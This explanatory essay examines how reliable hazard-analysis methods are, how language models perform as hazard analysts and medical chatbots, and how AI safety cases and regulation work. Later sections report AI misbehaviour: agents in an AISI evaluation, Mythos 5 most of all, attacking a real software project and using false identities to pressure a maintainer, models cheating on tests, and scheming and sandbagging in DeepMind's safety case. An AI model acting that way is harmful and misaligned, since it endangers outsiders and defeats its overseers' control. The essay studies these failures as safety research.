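| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.38 | 0.49 |

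For the first column, the coefficient is (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 600 ÷ 1,600 = 0.38. The analysts agree equally well in both columns, but the second column has 900 extra links that neither analyst drew, which raise the coefficient to 0.49. A low false alarm rate therefore means little when most options are obviously wrong. Coefficients are also only roughly comparable between methods with different numbers of options.

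### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

The largest of these tests, reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and colleagues, 2023), used the Uber crash. The researchers trained safety and human-factors practitioners in AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet. Participants practised each method for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, then spent an hour applying it alone to the crash. They repeated the whole process four weeks later. Thirty people completed both rounds, which gave 90 comparisons between an analyst's first and second attempts. The researchers also made 270 comparisons between different analysts, using 10 of the more experienced participants.

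| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean coefficient) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (median coefficient) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Different analysts: hit rate for placing causes in the diagram | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| Different analysts: hit rate for linking causes (AcciMap) or classifying them (the others) | 27% | 56% | 44% |

The researchers had set 80% as an acceptable hit rate, and no method reached it. AcciMap's links had the lowest rate. Even analysts who repeated their own analysis a month later reproduced only 36% of the links on average. Paths such as the one from the governor's invitation to the operator's late reaction are therefore the part of an AcciMap that another analyst is least likely to reproduce, although they are also what distinguishes it from a list.

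CAST was the most reliable method between analysts. This weakens the case for AcciMap, which Stanton and colleagues chose when they had no evidence on CAST's reliability. But CAST's lead is less certain than it would be with 270 independent comparisons. The comparisons come from 10 people and count each pair in both directions, so there are only 45 different pairs for each method. The CAST exercise also involved 17 causes, compared with 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet, so analysts had about twice as long for each one.

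The reliability study cites some support for this lead from Goncalves Filho and colleagues, who examined four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap.

The 30 participants were experienced in safety work but not in these methods. Before the training, only eight rated their expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and two did so for CAST. Specialists in the methods might agree with each other more than these participants did.

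The researchers also made agreement easier by giving participants the list of causes and, for CAST, the finished control structure. They acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures. Google, which trains its engineers in STPA, reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that building a useful control structure was very hard to teach in a two-day workshop. The rest of the analysis depends on that step, which the test does not cover.

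### Tests against an expert's analysis

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of the same three methods, compared participants' results with an expert analysis. All three methods had similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

The same research group also tested three methods that analysts use before an accident: STPA, EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links) and Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System). With EAST-BL, analysts map how tasks, people and information are connected and consider what would happen if each connection broke. With Net-HARMS, they look for risks in each task and for new risks that arise when problems in different tasks interact. Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate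 for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them.

STPA performed best in a smaller comparison. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), four analysts assessed an imaginary workplace, each with a different method (STPA, FRAM, EAST-BL or Net-HARMS). Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews coefficient and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But because only one analyst used each method, the study can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the analyst.

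These results are more credible because the researchers had no obvious reason to favour the methods that did best. Several of the researchers had helped to develop AcciNet or Net-HARMS, whereas CAST and STPA came from Leveson's group at MIT.

### What happens when analysts pool their results

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the results of individuals using Net-HARMS with an expert analysis. The individuals' results had poor validity, but validity improved significantly when the researchers combined their lists.

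Simple arithmetic explains why pooling finds more. Suppose each of five analysts independently finds 40% of the real risks and also lists 10% of the candidates that are not real risks. The chance that all five miss a given real risk is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But their mistakes also add up:

| What the team keeps | Real risks found | False risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst's list | 40% | 10% |
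| Anything that at least one of the five lists | 92% | 41% |
| Only what at least two of the five list | 66% | 8% |

The reliability study objects to pooling on the grounds that combining noisy analyses produces more noise. Requiring two people to name a risk removes most of the false ones, and in this example the team still does better than one analyst on both measures. However, the rule has a serious drawback in a sociotechnical analysis because it discards real risks that only one person knows about. For example, the night nurse may be the only one who knows that doctors sometimes order insulin aloud and leave out the rate.

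Salmon argues in the 2020 discussion that low agreement can be a good sign, because a manager, a regulator and a front-line worker see different parts of the system and will describe different risks, which makes their combined analysis more complete. This is a good reason to choose analysts with different jobs, but it does not explain why the same analyst, in the same job, draws different links for the same crash four weeks later.

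### The weakness of the reference

All of these validity tests depend on the reference being right. In most of them, the reference is an analysis by experts, sometimes the researchers themselves. Dallat wrote the Net-HARMS reference with Salmon, and other specialists reviewed it. Specialists who then looked at the participants' "false alarms" thought some might be credible risks. If so, the participants were marked down for finding risks the experts had missed.

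The Tempe crash shows how easily a reference can be wrong. The final report confirmed that Uber seldom reviewed the video of its operators, but a reference based on the early reports would have counted any suspicion of this as a false alarm.

The scores therefore measure how well people reproduce an expert's opinion. They have some value, because a newly trained analyst who misses most of what an expert sees probably needs more training. But a high score would not prove that either person had found the hazards that matter, and a low score may partly reflect gaps in the expert's work. A stronger test would compare the analysts' predictions with what later goes wrong.

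### Google's outages

Google has come closest to such a test, in its work on keeping its services running. Mylius describes a pilot published in 2021 in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a Google system. They identified defects and judged that doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes another incident in detail. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. Lowering a limit below what the service needs is an obvious unsafe action. An analyst using STPA asks why that might happen, and one possible answer is that the program receives a usage figure that is too low. In 2021 the program received such a figure for a critical service. The software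 waited several weeks before applying the new limit so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice that a change was pending. When the change took effect, it caused a significant outage.

The program handled the figure it received as its designers intended, so testing its calculations would not have found the problem. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program adjusted limits but much less to how it received usage data, a pattern that Falzone and Treynor Sloss report is common in Google's systems. They also report that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that together the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios.

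This evidence has an advantage over an expert's reference, because the outages happened. But the judgement that STPA would have prevented four of them is weak. The engineers could have known about the incidents when they decided which defects would have caused them, and hindsight makes such connections look obvious. The claim also assumes that Google would have fixed the defects before the incidents, even though they were a few items on a long list. Nobody reports how many of the scenarios would never have caused an outage. There was also no comparison group, so two good engineers who spent five months reviewing the same system in the usual way might have found the same defects.

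Once Google changes a system to prevent a scenario, nobody can observe whether it would have happened. A study could instead use systems that have already had outages. Engineers who don't know about the outages would review design documents written before them, half using STPA and half using their normal review, with equal time. Independent judges would then count how many of the outages each group had foreseen, which would measure validity against real events. Including systems without outages would help to show how many warnings were unnecessary.

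### Judgement that others can check

Human-factors researchers disagree about how much the poor scores matter. In the 2020 discussion, Read distinguishes tools that measure something, such as a fatigue scale, from methods that help people understand a complex system. Two fatigue scores for the same person should match, but Read doubts that the same standard suits an AcciMap. Stanton replies that nobody will take the profession seriously if it cannot show that its methods work. He accepts that high reliability may be undesirable when a team wants creative ideas, since it could narrow the range of possibilities. But in a large safety-critical project, several analysts must combine their results, so they need to agree much more closely.

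Stanton's distinction applies to these cases. Low agreement mattered little when the infusion pump team was looking for ideas about a device that nobody had built. It would matter much more if a developer cited a single STPA in a safety case as evidence that the analysis had found the important hazards.

Defenders of the methods can also answer that structured analysis still relies on judgement but makes that judgement easier to audit. An STPA links each safety constraint to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss, and Mylius values the method partly for this traceability. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, published their tables, so a reader can see that they left one column blank for every command. A reader could not have found this gap if they had reported only that experts had considered the commands.

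This advantage applies only to what is in the analysis. A blank cell is easy to notice, but a controller or loss that was never listed leaves no blank cell. Someone also has to do the audit, and there is little evidence on how often anyone does.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Because STPA is laborious, analysts may want to give some of the work to a language model, as Carlucci and colleagues did. Early tests of models working alone were discouraging. Thomas found in *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) that ChatGPT missed satellite hazards that human practitioners had identified, and that its answers departed from guidance in the STPA handbook while confidently stating that they applied it. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM. Neither model considered the system as a whole or built on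 its earlier answers.

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested four models on a hazard study of a process plant, in which analysts look for the causes and effects of deviations such as too little flow. Only 19 to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

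Large language models give better results when people guide the work. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, questioned models interactively and thought the models could help an analyst. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reported high accuracy when models completed parts of real STPAs, though the researchers were testing their own software. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured workflow produced better hazard lists than an ordinary model and took experts less time than a workshop. However, the lists were less complete than those of experts working alone.

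The largest recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models hazard analyses from the car industry. The full collection has 3,000 cases, all about a car that accelerates when it should not. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

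The models were good at identifying who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but poor at assigning the safety level. Their best score for that task was 0.261 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights rare and common levels equally, compared with 0.171 for a few simple hand-written rules. The rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. They dismissed as QM 41.0% of the cases that experts had rated A to C, up from 14.9%.

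Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of hazards as plausible, but these accounts often differed from the experts'. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the expert's chain of events. The models tended to leave out details such as a bend or a slippery surface, in some cases perhaps because the scenario summary did not include them. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the summary does not.

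The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the answers before settling their differences. That is far higher than the agreement among the analysts of the Tempe crash, but the tasks were different. The engineers had just trained together on the definitions and were checking existing answers against them, and people agree more easily when checking an answer than when producing one.

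Repeatability is a separate problem. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present an STPA tool that lists every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, then requires the model to fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. This prevents blank columns like the one Carlucci and colleagues left, but it cannot ensure that the entries are right. The tool also logs every request to the model, so a reviewer can trace a result to the prompt that produced it.

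Measured agreement between the outputs of different models depended heavily on how the items were matched. An early version of the comparison reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching by meaning instead of shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Tests of human analysts have the same problem when the analysts write their own lists of hazards, which is one reason to give them a fixed list, as the Tempe test did.

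Tetteh and colleagues also reported that one of their promising early results disappeared when they repeated it with fixed random settings. A team that uses a model for hazard analysis should therefore repeat the analysis, preferably with different models. The team should also write its own list of hazards before reading the model's, since people who start from a long, plausible draft may never think of what it left out.

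## Combining system analysis with tests of the model

Hazard analyses depend heavily on who does them, whereas a benchmark gives much the same score whoever runs it. Developers therefore have good reason to want model scores as evidence of safety, but the scores help only if they predict what happens when people use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested whether scores predict this, in a study of 1,298 adults in the UK.

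### A trial of medical chatbots with the public

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

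When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

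The conversations lost information in both directions:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared before the condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more disappeared afterward. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important symptoms, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later.

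People also had trouble using the replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbots told one person to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

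None of the participants was ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms such as a headache, and they may have given up sooner than people with real symptoms would. But the control group had no more reason to try hard, so low motivation alone does not explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

### What simulated patients missed

Trials with people are slow, so developers would like a faster substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two, starting with giving the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

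They then had another language model play the patient in ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A developer who ran only this simulation would have learned that conversation loses information, but would have underestimated the loss by at least 26 percentage points.

The simulation was even less useful for finding the dangerous scenarios. In naming conditions, people did no better on the scenarios where the simulated patients did better. In choosing an action, the two groups' results were weakly related.

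One likely reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the best action or none did. Real people varied much more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have withheld a symptom to test the chatbot.

### Tests of newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would do better.

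In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, using scripted and simulated patients instead of people. Each of their four cases opens with a vague message. In one, a patient who is vomiting blames food poisoning and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, a combination that can be life-threatening.

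In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, none of the first replies did this. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or medication, which would have revealed the diabetes.

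Each combination ran only once, early advice is not always harmful, and the study cannot show what a real patient would have done next. But it suggests that newer models are weak at the point where many of Bean's participants went wrong, because a person who leaves out a symptom depends on the chatbot to ask about it. Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in more than half of the emergencies. Measuring how much of the gap remains would take another trial with people.

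### One safety case for both kinds of evidence

The three layers of evaluation help a developer decide what to test, but someone still has to connect the results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), proposes a way to do this in a safety case. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy), integrated (joining the social and technical evidence) and grounded (building on established safety practice).

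The argument has four parts, and each supports the one above it. A developer of a medical chatbot for the public might fill them in like this:

| Part | What it has to establish | Possible evidence for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | Whether people who write poor English get worse advice |
| System safety | The whole system is safe enough, both in its intended setting and outside it | A trial with members of the public, and a study of how people decide to seek care |
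| Model for a specific purpose | The model meets requirements that come from the system's hazards | Tests of whether it asks about urgent signs before it gives advice |
| General-purpose model | The capabilities of the underlying model do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Red-teaming and tests for deception |

A system may need only one of the two kinds of model argument, but a chatbot built on a general-purpose model would probably need both. Habli and colleagues cite the FRAM study of the infusion pump as an example of evidence for the system part, because it describes the setting in which the pump would work. For the general-purpose part, their example is a red-teaming exercise by the British and American safety institutes on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

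The parts have to be traceable to one another, so that a reader can follow a hazard in the hospital to a test result. The York researchers show this with a model that recommends doses of a drug for raising blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient, so the researchers counted large changes and found them in 35% of the model's recommendations, compared with 3% of clinicians' decisions in the same cases. After they changed the training to penalise large changes, the model's share fell to 8%.

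A general accuracy test might not have counted sudden changes. Someone had to identify the clinical hazard before writing a test for it. The remaining 8% is more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the system part of the safety case would have to include a justification for it or another safeguard, such as a limit on how fast the pump can change the dose.

A developer could combine the chatbot studies in the same way. Bean's trial found that people leave out symptoms, so the developer could require the model to ask for missing facts and use scripted patients like Hua's to check each new version cheaply. A second trial with people would then show whether the change had helped. Tests with scripted patients are a poor way to discover how people fail, but they can check a specific behaviour once a trial has shown that it matters.

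The York method also marks places where the argument needs a separate case for confidence, such as the claim that the analysts have identified all the hazardous scenarios. The low agreement between analysts in the reliability studies gives reason to doubt this claim if it rests on one team's work.

BIG is still mostly a template, and Habli and colleagues say that the field urgently needs worked examples from real AI systems. They also acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea looks sensible, not because conclusive evidence supports it. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

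### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows what can happen when the argument about the model is much more detailed than the argument about the system. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, here meaning its knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running.
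2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the argument, spending about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but found important gaps.

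Several criticisms concern the scope of the safety case. It does not specify whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and filters that the company might attach to it. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers asked for a model of the system surrounding the AI and suggested a control structure like those used in STPA. Without one, a reader cannot tell who would notice a harmful change or what they could do about it.

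The reviewers also judged the test results to be weaker evidence than DeepMind's argument requires. The results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show the relevant abilities in DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks those abilities in deployment. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

DeepMind's first step partly assumes that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The review offers two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

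The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital example is weaker because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate scheming, but a scheming model with the same access could do as much damage with a single change that nobody checked properly.

The reviewers also doubted that employees could supervise a model as they supervise one another. A model can produce more work than people can read, and the people who check that work are subject to automation bias and alert fatigue. The evidence on coding agents supports this concern.

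DeepMind may have written this safety case as a research exercise rather than to decide on deployment, but the reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias in the people who write a safety case. This approach is good for finding gaps but less suited to judging how likely they are to matter. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had some of the missing material.

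### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Some researchers go further and conclude that it makes no sense to call a model safe at all. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues from Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety that only a whole system of people, software and organisations can be safe. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots receive updates and train for surprises. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do serious harm if its users want to persecute someone.

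Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the history of disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They argue that AI companies treat benchmark scores as if they measured safety, and add filters and guard models without examining how the whole system behaves. They consider such measures necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. In one of their examples, Boeing argued that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, pilots did not know this, and fatal crashes followed.

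The trials with people support much of this position. Medical knowledge did not make the chatbots useful to the public, and in Copenhagen an accurate model did not measurably improve dispatchers' decisions. The evidence is weaker for Dobbe's suggestion that many safety-critical settings should avoid general-purpose AI and use simpler models. The fall in errors at Penda's clinics, where the assistant ran on GPT-4o, suggests that a general-purpose model can have a place in a well-designed system.

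The main objection to the position is that some hazards begin with what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people in a system act in good faith, which is usually reasonable for nurses or dispatchers. FRAM rests on a similar assumption, which would fail for an agent that deceived its overseers. A workflow diagram cannot show whether a particular model would deceive them.

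STPA can include the possibility that an agent will misbehave, as Mylius did by assuming that an agent might steal code. But an analyst who writes "the agent deceives the reviewer" in a table still doesn't know whether a given model would do this once in ten tasks or once in a million. Only tests of that model or experience with it can provide an estimate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs tests of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In a separate analysis of cyber tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that the rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The institute inferred that training methods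 strongly affect this behaviour, so a developer cannot predict it from a capability score.

The York researchers offer a way to settle part of the dispute. They agree that safety depends on context, but point out that some behaviours are worrying in any context, such as hiding abilities during a test or undermining oversight. They suggest that developers establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, without calling it safe, and assess its safety once they know where it will be used. Dobbe could accept this and still hold that safety is a property of the system. The practical disagreement would then be about how much effort to devote to each kind of evidence.

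### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

An incident in July 2026 makes it possible to compare the two explanations, because investigators examined both the system and the model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

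In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's report identifies several weaknesses in the test:

- The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.
- It had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, in order to measure what the models could do.
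- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve as intended.
- No monitoring system was watching the agents during the evaluation.

The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had been going on since 25 July.

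AISI had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider the decision quickly enough as models improved. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a hazard for an AI developer. An STPA of the evaluation might therefore have identified the problem in advance, whereas a better model score would not have.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with others at AI companies and told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring (*AI agents went rogue again*). In one group of cases, Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet.

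But the models behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the counts are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

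Experiments that replayed the situation are more informative. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The other models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun, which may have affected their behavior, but the difference is large.

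AISI also investigated the model's reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that adding a statement that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

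The incident therefore resulted from both the institute's weak controls and the model's dispositions. If the institute had restricted the agents' internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, whatever its dispositions. If the institute had tested only the other models, the same weak controls would probably have led to few or no incidents and might have stayed in place.

The systems explanation is the better guide to preventing a recurrence. AISI (2026) has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The findings about the model matter more to its other users, because the model keeps its dispositions in settings with different controls. They also affect the next hazard analysis, because an analyst who knows about the replays would not repeat AISI's assumption that it was not clearly necessary to tell a model with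 alignment training to leave outsiders alone.

AISI and Anthropic were each investigating their own work. Each had some reason to emphasise the other's part in the incident, but both published evidence against themselves. AISI said in August it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the case.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring human-factors evidence. It classes uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits and sorting emergency calls as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training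 and authority.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses above, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The study of trained drivers in automated cars suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. A provider could read Article 14 more strictly and measure how often overseers catch planted errors, but the Act does not require such a test. Dobbe warns that the product standards meant to support the Act focus on technical measures and will not be enough.

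California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents and send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that gave poor advice to thousands of separate patients would probably fall outside that definition, even if the total were greater.

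Neither law requires a developer to run a trial like Bean's or to publish a control structure. Audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them are still uncommon. The work involved is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier developer, since the review of DeepMind's safety case took only about four person-months. The reviewers could do it because DeepMind chose to publish its argument, but they lacked what they needed most, a description of the deployed system.
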